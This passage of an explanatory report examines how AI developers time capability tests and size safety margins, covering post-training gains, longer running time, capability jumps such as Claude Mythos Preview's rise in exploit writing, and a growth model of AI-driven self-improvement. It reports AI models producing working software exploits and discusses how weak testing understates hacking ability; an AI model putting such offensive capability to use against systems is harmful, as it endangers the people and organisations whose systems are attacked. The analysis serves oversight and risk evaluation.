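| Agent software that tries actions, reviews them and tries again | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
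| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions to coding puzzles | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed improvements helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would have. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

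These figures are rough for several reasons. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results, which were often meant to show a new method at its best. A large gain can also reflect how little extra training helps with a particular task, rather than how much the improvement helps. When they fitted a trend line to one combination of methods on a hard mathematics benchmark, they got a gain of 1.2 million, and they took such implausible numbers as a sign that the line did not describe the real relationship. They also suspected that combining several improvements on the same task would produce a gain much smaller than the product of their separate gains.

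A developer should not copy the figures straight into *E* either, because testers in 2026 already ask models to reason step by step and give them tools, so those gains are part of the test result. *E* should cover only what someone adds afterwards. But if one new method with a typical gain appears between two tests, *E* is about 5. That uses up a 4-times margin, and the model could cross the capability threshold without any more training. A 6-times margin would have a factor of 1.2 left, which is one month of growth at nine times a year. For the imaginary developer with six-monthly tests, replacing *E* = 2 with *E* = 5 raises the margin it needs from 13 times to 32.

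Newer measurements support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) examined models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their training computation, then used the curve to convert a reasoning model's score into an equivalent amount of computation. By this estimate, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did as well on a test of difficult science questions as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about nine times the training computation. Across several benchmarks and two companies' models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10, although the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more computation to train. Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which earlier model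 each reasoning model was built on, so the central value could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

Later steps in the same kind of training came quickly. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning computation as o1, four months after o1's release. If a developer tested every six months, the whole increase could have happened between two tests.

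Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best methods available, treating the result as a lower bound, and adding a safety margin. The developer can create that margin by lowering the pass mark, or by counting a model as over the alert threshold when it passes fewer of the tasks. They also think a developer could use a smaller margin if it monitors how customers use the model and can cut off a dangerous improvement. That is reasonable when customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, but it doesn't work once somebody has stolen the weights or the developer has published them.

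### Longer running time

A user can run a model for longer without retraining it or developing a new method. Paying for ten times the computation lets the model reason for longer, try more approaches and check its work. Researchers call this inference scaling, because inference is the computation a model performs when it answers.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for converting running computation into training computation. Earlier studies had found that a tenfold increase in running computation often improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in training computation. Ord uses an exponent of 0.7, so multiplying running computation by *k* has the same effect as multiplying training computation by *k*^0.7. Ten times the running computation is then worth 10^0.7, or about 5, times the training computation. Under this rule, a 7-fold increase in running computation is enough to use up a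 4-fold margin, and a 13-fold increase is enough to use up a 6-fold margin.

The exchange rate may be lower than that. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain in Anthropic's Claude models, so each accounted for about a threefold improvement. The longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), for which Ord's rule would have predicted a five- to eightfold gain. Both estimates are rough, so a three- to fivefold gain seems a fair range for a tenfold increase in thinking on tasks where more thinking helps.

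Ord saw two limits on this route. The first is that many of the techniques he knew of stopped improving at a certain level, however long they ran, although he noted that companies were quickly raising that level. The second is the amount of computation required. If each task needs 100 times as much, a company can run only 1% as many copies at once. This limit matters more for some thresholds than others, because a company that wants to automate its research needs a great many copies, while an attacker trying to break into one network needs very few.

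AISI has not seen the plateau in hacking at any budget it has tried. It tested seven models on simulated networks, one of them a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the limit of the test. Newer models brought a larger gain than bigger budgets did. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later.

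A test with a small budget therefore understates what a model could do for a patient attacker, which makes *U* larger. In AISI's set of narrower hacking tasks, models solved about 8% only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. A small budget cuts off the long tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human one minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. The thresholds mostly concern tasks that take people weeks or longer.

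Budgets that large are expensive, but a tester can run the same tasks at several smaller budgets and extrapolate. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time with 10 million tokens and gains 5 points with each doubling. At 100 million tokens, 3.3 doublings further, it should succeed about 47% of the time. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and its curves could shift with more data. A developer that extrapolates this way should allow for that uncertainty.

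The line's slope also differs between fields. The Decoder reports that on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model plateaued within the standard budget. More running time helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. This is a reason to set a wider margin for hacking and AI research than for fields where feedback is slow or missing, such as advising on laboratory work when the model cannot see the result.

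Further training can make the gains from longer running time available at a lower cost. A developer can let a model work for a long time on many problems, keep the best answers, and train a new model to produce them directly. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The original network chose moves with the help of a long search, and further training taught it to predict the search's results, so it played better without searching. After such training, an ability that testers had seen only with a very large budget may be available to any customer at the normal price.

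### Why training-compute triggers miss these gains

A trigger based on training computation would miss most of this. Fine-tuning that uses 1% as much computation as the original run raises total training computation by 1%, and letting the model run longer does not raise it at all. A developer waiting for a fourfold rise would see no reason to test.

Effective compute is better in principle, but if the developer measures it during pre-training, as Anthropic planned to in its 2025 policy, it also misses improvements made afterward. Only the calendar trigger would then catch a new tool or reasoning method.

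Laws have the same weakness. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An American executive order used a threshold of 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations and then run with 10,000 times the usual computation. By his rule, it would perform about as well as a model trained with 10^27 operations, but neither threshold would cover it. Under the European law, the Commission can also designate a model on the basis of its capabilities. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects regulators with few staff to rely on the threshold anyway, because it helps them decide where to look.

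Adding running time to the legal threshold would be complicated because, as Ord points out, the rule would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. A company can handle this more easily than a legislature because it can approve a model only for the running budgets and tools it has tested, and require a new test before anyone raises the budget or adds tools. This keeps *E* small as long as the company controls access.

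### How the companies' rules changed

Anthropic set out the first explicit safety margin in September 2023, at a sixfold increase in effective compute. A fourfold increase triggered a test, even in the middle of a training run. The remaining factor of 1.5 allowed training to continue during the tests, for about 2.2 months if effective compute grew ninefold a year. If the margin failed and a model passed the next level during training, the policy required staff to lock down access to its weights immediately, and the company's leaders would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic expected that more dangerous levels might require testing at every doubling.

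Google left itself less room in 2024. It planned to design its tests so that a model was sure to trigger an alert before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. This margin equaled the interval between tests, so a model that just missed the alert at one test could reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time to prepare unless Google paused further work.

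Both schemes assumed that a company could tell how far a model was from a threshold, measured in effective compute. Anthropic found that it couldn't do this reliably. It reported in its October 2024 review of the policy's first year that, in the domain where its tests had not established the 6-times margin, it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

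To place an alert threshold six times below a capability threshold in effective compute, a developer needs to know what a model at the capability threshold would score and how scores fall as effective compute shrinks. It can measure how scores fall by testing smaller models, but it has no model at the capability threshold to test. The developer can instead define the alert threshold by an easier ability that must come first, as Anthropic did for AI research. Anthropic considered it safe to assume that a model could not automate research if it could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This ability is much easier to test, but nobody can say how many times more effective compute a model needs to automate research than to complete those tasks.

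Anthropic disclosed in the same review that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, using the extra time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

Extending the interval from three months to six is a good trade if the extra work on elicitation would reduce *U* by a larger factor than effective compute grows in the added time. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute grows 1.7 times in three months and 3 times in six, so the longer interval uses up an extra factor of 1.7. A larger reduction in *U* is plausible for a team whose tests had lacked basic techniques, as some of Anthropic's had. At 81-fold growth, the longer interval uses up an extra factor of 3, and better elicitation would rarely make up for it. By comparison, effective compute grows only about 2% in three days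 at the slower rate.

Under the version in force in May 2025, a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements triggered a full round of tests, which the company aimed to finish within about a month. Combining the two triggers makes testing more frequent when growth speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the six-month trigger comes first, because a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months. If it grows 81-fold a year, the fourfold rise comes first, after 3.8 months. The safety margin also has to cover the month of testing. With six months between tests, one month to complete them and two months for safeguards, effective compute grows 5.2-fold over the nine months at the slower rate.

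The policy also required some allowance for *E*. To pass, a model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic wanted to allow for a customer fine-tuning the model, or a thief stealing and improving it, in the months after the test. It did not put a number on the allowance, and acknowledged that such effects were very hard to estimate.

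Since its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy has based its timetable on risk reports published every three to six months. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a riskier model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. Growth over 30 days is 1.2-fold at the ordinary rate and 1.4-fold at the doubled rate, which is acceptable. The weakness is that the 30 days begin only when the company determines that the risk has risen significantly.

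Google has replaced fixed numbers with a rule that adapts. Under its April 2026 framework, Google designs alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If progress makes the margin seem inadequate, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. It can also move an alert threshold that a model has already reached, provided the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. Google tries to allow for *E* by testing models with the agent software and running time that people are likely to use.

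A developer may need to raise an alert threshold that goes off too early. If the imaginary developer adopted the 32-times margin that it seemed to need, the alert would go off about 19 months before the model reached the capability threshold. Staff would see repeated alerts without the model reaching that threshold, and might stop taking them seriously. But a company under pressure to release a model also has a reason to decide that the alert threshold was too low. Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with this by requiring a pause, an analysis and new tests before training could continue.

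Google's framework gives no figure for the safety margin or the time between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave an earlier version with similar wording a score of 10% for test frequency. The researchers objected that the schedule depended partly on noticing a gain in capability, which might by then be too large for the safeguards to catch up.

The margin condition supports their objection. Suppose growth rises from 9 to 81 times a year just after a test. By the next test six months later, effective compute has grown ninefold, well past a 4- or 6-times margin, and the developer learns of the change only then. With a 6-times margin and two months of preparation, the developer would have to test about every three months while growth was still at the slower rate to be safe against this change, with no allowance for *E* or *U*.

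## Judging whether capabilities jump

The margin condition relies on a developer knowing roughly how fast its models improve. A single large gain can violate the condition even if the average rate of progress stays the same. The margin a developer needs therefore depends on how often capabilities jump. Researchers have disagreed about this for years, partly because they use "jump" to mean four different things.

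A capability jump can be any of four things. In abrupt learning, a model changes suddenly because it acquires a new mechanism over a short stretch of training. In a scoring effect, the model improves steadily but its score leaps because of how the test counts success. A release step is a large difference between two models that a developer tests one after the other, with a lot of training or a new method in between. In a threshold effect, a small, ordinary gain carries a model past a point where the consequences change, for example from needing an expert's help with an attack to needing none.

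The remedies differ too. Testing more often breaks a release step into smaller ones, a better scoring method removes a scoring effect, and a well-placed threshold addresses a threshold effect. Abrupt learning is the hardest to guard against, because the only early signs may be inside the model.

### The case for sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper plots test scores against training computation and identifies dozens of tasks on which models stayed near chance across a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was very poor at three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning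 in two sentences, even the largest versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Google's PaLM did better than guessing, but only at 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring caused the pattern, but thought it could not be the whole explanation because they also saw sudden rises on simple classification tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pre-training loss instead of size and gave this view further support. On some tasks, models of different sizes all stayed near chance until their loss fell below about the same value, then began to improve. The pattern remained with scores that give partial credit.

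Researchers have also observed abrupt learning directly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that language models learn for continuing patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. The models formed this mechanism within a short period early in training and became much better at using earlier text at the same time.

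Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more general argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans build spacecraft. If fairly small changes to a design had such a large effect once, they might do so again in AI.

He also discussed the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. Each layer slightly raised the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. The reaction died out while that number was below one, but once it was even slightly above one, the reaction kept growing until someone stopped it. This was a threshold effect, since the last layer was no different from the others. Fermi's team was not surprised, because they had measured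 the neutrons as the stack grew and worked out which layer would take the number past one.

### The case for smooth progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the apparent jumps to the choice of metric. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other requires the model to rank the correct option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden rise became steady. They also used harsh scoring to make image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

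Jumps can still be real despite this result, although people sometimes cite it as proof that they aren't. An exploit that is 90% correct usually doesn't work, so an all-or-nothing score may describe the danger better than one that gives partial credit. The result is useful to developers because a partial-credit score is often available too, and it starts to change earlier.

Signs of an ability can appear inside a network before its test score jumps. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on a kind of addition. Its score on new problems stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. They examined the weights and found that the mechanism responsible had been forming well before the rise. But they knew what to look for only because they had already worked out how the finished network solved the problem,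 and nobody can yet do that for an ability such as hacking in a large model.

Paul Christiano made the general argument for smooth progress in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Because many companies compete to build useful AI, someone will probably build and sell a slightly worse system before anyone builds an extremely capable one. He thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, so easy gains remained when that ability began to matter. AI companies pursue useful abilities all the time and should leave fewer such gains. In debates with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that people cannot tell from a smooth curve of average prediction error which abilities will arrive at which point on it.

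Both sides can find some support in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 37 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the atomic bomb, the George Washington Bridge and a ceramic superconductor. Another 53 events were smaller or less certain. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because it suspected they contained a jump, so these numbers don't give a base rate.

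The two sides disagree mostly about changes much larger than the ones that break a gate. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and AI Impacts counted jumps of ten or more years of progress. A safety margin covers only months. An AI model that arrives six months early would barely affect either analysis, but at ninefold annual growth, those six months are a threefold increase, which would use up most of a fourfold margin. A developer who agrees entirely with Christiano may therefore still need to plan for jumps.

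### Why long tasks seem to jump

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps in sequence, and a model completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. It completes the whole attack with probability *p*^20. The table shows how much this depends on the length of the task:

| Success per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
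| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A modest-looking increase in the success rate on each step, from 90% to 99%, turns a model that usually fails a 20-step task into one that usually succeeds.

Now suppose progress is steady, with the error rate per step halving with each new model, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. On the 100-step task, the four models would succeed 0.003%, 0.6%, 8% and 28% of the time. If testers gave the second model 100 attempts, they would more likely than not see no successes, and they might conclude that the ability was far away, even though it would be only two models from succeeding in more than a quarter of attempts.

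In real tasks, some steps are harder than others, and a model can recover from mistakes. Recovery can make the rise even steeper. If a model that succeeds on 90% of steps learns to detect every failure and retry once, its success per step rises to 99%, and its success on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%. If it detects only half of its failures, its success on the task rises to 32%. A model could therefore pass a threshold by getting better at checking its own work, even if its hacking skills don't improve.

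ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI used on Astra, shows the pattern in real models. It divides the writing of an exploit into 16 stages and records how many a model reaches. Anthropic published these results with its Claude Opus 5 model:

| Model | Average stages reached, out of 16 | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
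| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the average score rose 1.8 times and the number of complete exploits rose about 50 times. Part of the difference between these figures is a scoring effect, but the large rise in the average shows that the model also improved. Someone who counted only complete exploits would have seen almost no capability in Opus 4.8, even though it was already getting a third of the way to a complete exploit on average.

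A gate on the whole task should therefore be paired with a second measurement that can detect weaker ability. Testers can score each step separately, and can start the model partway through the task so that an early failure doesn't hide what it could do later. They can also give the model many more attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues sampled answers until one was correct, which let them measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero.

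The developer can then set its alert threshold by the error rate per step. Suppose the capability threshold is 50% success on the 20-step task, which corresponds to an error rate of 3.4% per step. To get a warning one halving of the error rate before that point, the developer must set the alert at 24% success. To get a warning two halvings before, it must set the alert at 5%. An alert at 40% would give very little warning.

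### Predicting an ability before it appears

Better measurements allow better forecasts, and since 2024 several groups have tested their accuracy. The simplest method fits a curve to the scores of smaller models and extends it to larger ones. David Owen of Epoch AI tried this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). When he extended the curve over a tenfold increase in computation, his forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard tasks, and by about 18 for individual tasks. The larger error on individual tasks is a problem for gates, which usually depend on a few particular abilities.

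A second method first predicts a model's loss on a task, then uses that loss to predict its score. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made such forecasts from a series of small models, trained using 1% of the compute used for the target models. The forecasts were within 2 points on four multiple-choice tasks and off by an average of about 7 points on four others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

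These methods work worst when every smaller model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution. Fine-tuning models on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller model size, and using more data lowers that size further. By varying the amount of data, the researchers could estimate the size at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they predicted this correctly for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the ones they fine-tuned.

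A fourfold range matches the interval between tests in Anthropic's first policy, so such a forecast could cover the gap between one test and the next. But the method needs training examples of the ability being forecast, and the researchers tested it on school mathematics and exam questions. The method also forecasts only the effect of more pre-training.

### How Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview

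On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above its earlier models on many tests. The company had reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it widely internally, and it gave outside access only to selected partners. It also tried to measure how far the model departed from the earlier trend, which makes this the best-documented case of a jump.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into a single number. The index relies on item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different tests. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is

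score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer program finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. This works even if no model has taken every test, as long as the tests overlap in which models took them. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, one at 155 would score 73%, and one at 160 would score 88%. Above 170, every model would score more than 98%, so their scores would barely differ.

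Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a change of pace, the company plotted its best models' scores over time, fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen model (the breakpoint), and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 points a year after, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the slopes were 15.7 and 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3.

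The two ratios differ so much because only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had waited another two months to announce the same model, the later slope would have been about half as steep. A slope ratio is therefore a poor measure of a single jump.

The jump is better measured by how long ordinary progress would have taken to produce it, as AI Impacts did for older technologies. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. That gap equals about five months of progress, on top of the two months that had actually passed. If effective compute grew ninefold a year along that line, seven months of progress equals about a 3.6-fold increase in effective compute. That would just fit within a fourfold margin, leaving no room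 to prepare safeguards.

The yearly figures in the two cards are not directly comparable. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that Anthropic had tied the April scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that it corrected the mistake in the card for Opus 4.7. The ratios are unaffected, because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor and shifting it leaves them unchanged.

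The benchmarks are the bigger source of uncertainty. Most are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few help determine its score precisely. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to see how much the score varied. In a later version of the index, the model scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The width of that interval equals about six months of progress at the old rate. When Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models from the data, the upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably.

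### A larger jump in hacking

Epoch AI built a separate index from public results on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the industry's trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The margin condition has no term for a gain of this kind. Under the same assumption of ninefold growth, seven months corresponds to a factor of 3.6, with an interval of 1.7 to 11. The imaginary developer that tested monthly needed a margin of 5.2 times, and would need about 19 times to absorb one such jump as well. Few developers will accept a margin that wide for every ability, so it makes more sense to add the extra margin where jumps would do the most harm.

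The size of the jump was hard to see at first. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Some of the results also came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was barely better than GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger, so a company that relied on its tests of the early checkpoint would have missed most of the jump.

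Epoch AI also separates finding flaws from writing exploits for them, and the jump was clearly in writing exploits. A jump in finding flaws is less clear. Mythos Preview's partners reported far more flaws after it arrived, and in May the number of serious ones at 21 large organisations was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered the partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so much of the increase could have come from searching harder. On curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

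This pattern explains why the consequences changed so quickly. An attack needs both a flaw and an exploit, so its chance of success is roughly the chance of finding a usable flaw multiplied by the chance of exploiting it. A model that finds a usable flaw 80% of the time but can exploit it only 1% of the time succeeds in 0.8% of attempts. If it can exploit the flaw 80% of the time, it succeeds in 64%. In tests on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so very reliably. *5 Takes on Mythos* calls the result a dangerous threshold effect, which describes the consequences well, but the improvement in writing exploits was itself large.

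### What caused the jump

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. The company considers these interviews its most direct evidence, but it has kept the details of the research secret, sharing more only with outside reviewers. The source of the gains matters because gains from AI doing AI research could lead to further gains of the same kind, whereas a human discovery may happen only once.

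In *Claude Mythos #3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives a simpler explanation, that Mythos is larger than the Opus models and Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully. After allowing for size and elapsed time, he saw no break in the trend, though he considered being able to increase size again a break in itself. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, since human researchers could have worked out how to train the larger model. If he is right, the jump was a release step that Anthropic could have anticipated, because a developer knows how large a model it is about to train.

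*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay published the same month, instead credits the gains in hacking mainly to explicit and serious reinforcement learning, and doubts that a research breakthrough or a larger pre-training run was the main cause. But later evidence shows that such gains do not require special training. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but Opus 5 still produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench.

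Another objection is that Anthropic was only catching up. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale. By his analysis, Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview put Anthropic narrowly ahead without any acceleration across the industry. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis was meaningful. The public scores do show a gap before Mythos. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives Anthropic's February model 156 points and OpenAI's March model 160.

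Naam's comparison matters to a government watching the whole industry. It is less relevant to a company's own gates, which depend on how far its next model is from its last one. Mowshowitz similarly argued that Claude models had always done relatively poorly on the index, so one that didn't was a real change for anyone forecasting the next Claude model.

### What later models showed

A single model above the trend could be a one-time step or the start of faster growth, and only later models can show which. A step uses up part of the safety margin once, while faster growth uses up more of it in every interval between tests.

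Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the old line, well within the error. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as support for the explanation based on size. Opus 4.8 was also on the old line. These results are weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research, since Opus 4.7 came too soon afterwards to benefit much.

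Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test because it was more capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives it 161.3 points, 2.4 more than Mythos Preview nine weeks earlier, a rate of about 14 points a year and almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued, "simply shifted up" by the jump. METR tested the model independently and found results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, but METR's hardest tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

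The next models scored about the same. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a score of 162.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, 162.0. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend line, which weakens the explanation based on size, unless Opus 5 is also larger than its predecessors. At the old rate, the best score would have risen by three or four points since June, so the lead over the old trend may have been shrinking, but the intervals are eight to eleven points wide, too wide to tell.

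The evidence therefore favours a one-time step, at least up to September. Of the ten models that had set a new high for Anthropic by June, one had clearly jumped. One jump is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a developer should not set its margins as if jumps never happened.

The trend between jumps may also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures, including the public index, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Anthropic's August risk report mentioned early signs of possible acceleration, although its index showed none.

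An index of this kind is seriously limited as an alarm because it detects a jump only after the model has been built and tested. Forecasts based on the index can also go beyond the range of existing tests. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicted that Mythos Preview would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's collection took 30. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, doubted that the method used in the biology tests for Anthropic's November model would catch a step change in advance, though he agreed that this model was only a modest improvement and had not crossed the higher threshold. He also wanted Anthropic to say what result would have counted as crossing that threshold.

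## Modelling AI that speeds up its own development

The margin condition relies on a growth rate that a developer can estimate from past progress. This stops being safe once AI models do much of the research that produces the next models, because each better model then raises the growth rate. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months or less.

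AI models already do a large share of AI development work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that models completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

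Neither figure measures how much faster the company is moving. For that, a gate needs the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it.

The multiplier could become large because a company can run so many copies of a model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. At that rate, the models could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes expert-level models that cost no more to run than today's.

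### The growth model

Most analyses of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Hardware is held fixed. Let *A* be the efficiency of the AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same result takes half the computation. Let *E* be the amount of research effort. Then efficiency improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

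where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and if researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

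(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *k* is another constant. Each doubling of *A* brings twice as many researchers, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. The ratio *r* = λ/β tells which effect wins. If *r* is above 1, every doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, every doubling takes longer, even though AI is doing all the work.

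### Two cases that look alike at first

The table compares two developers whose software efficiency doubles in the first four months. Both have a λ of 1, but the first has a β of 0.5 and an *r* of 2, while the second has a β of 1.5 and an *r* of two thirds. The middle column shows steady growth for comparison.

| | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in months 1 to 6 | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.6 times |
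| Growth in months 7 to 12 | 21 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Time for the first fourfold rise | 6.8 months | 8 months | 9.7 months |
| Time for the second fourfold rise | 3.4 months | 8 months | 19 months |

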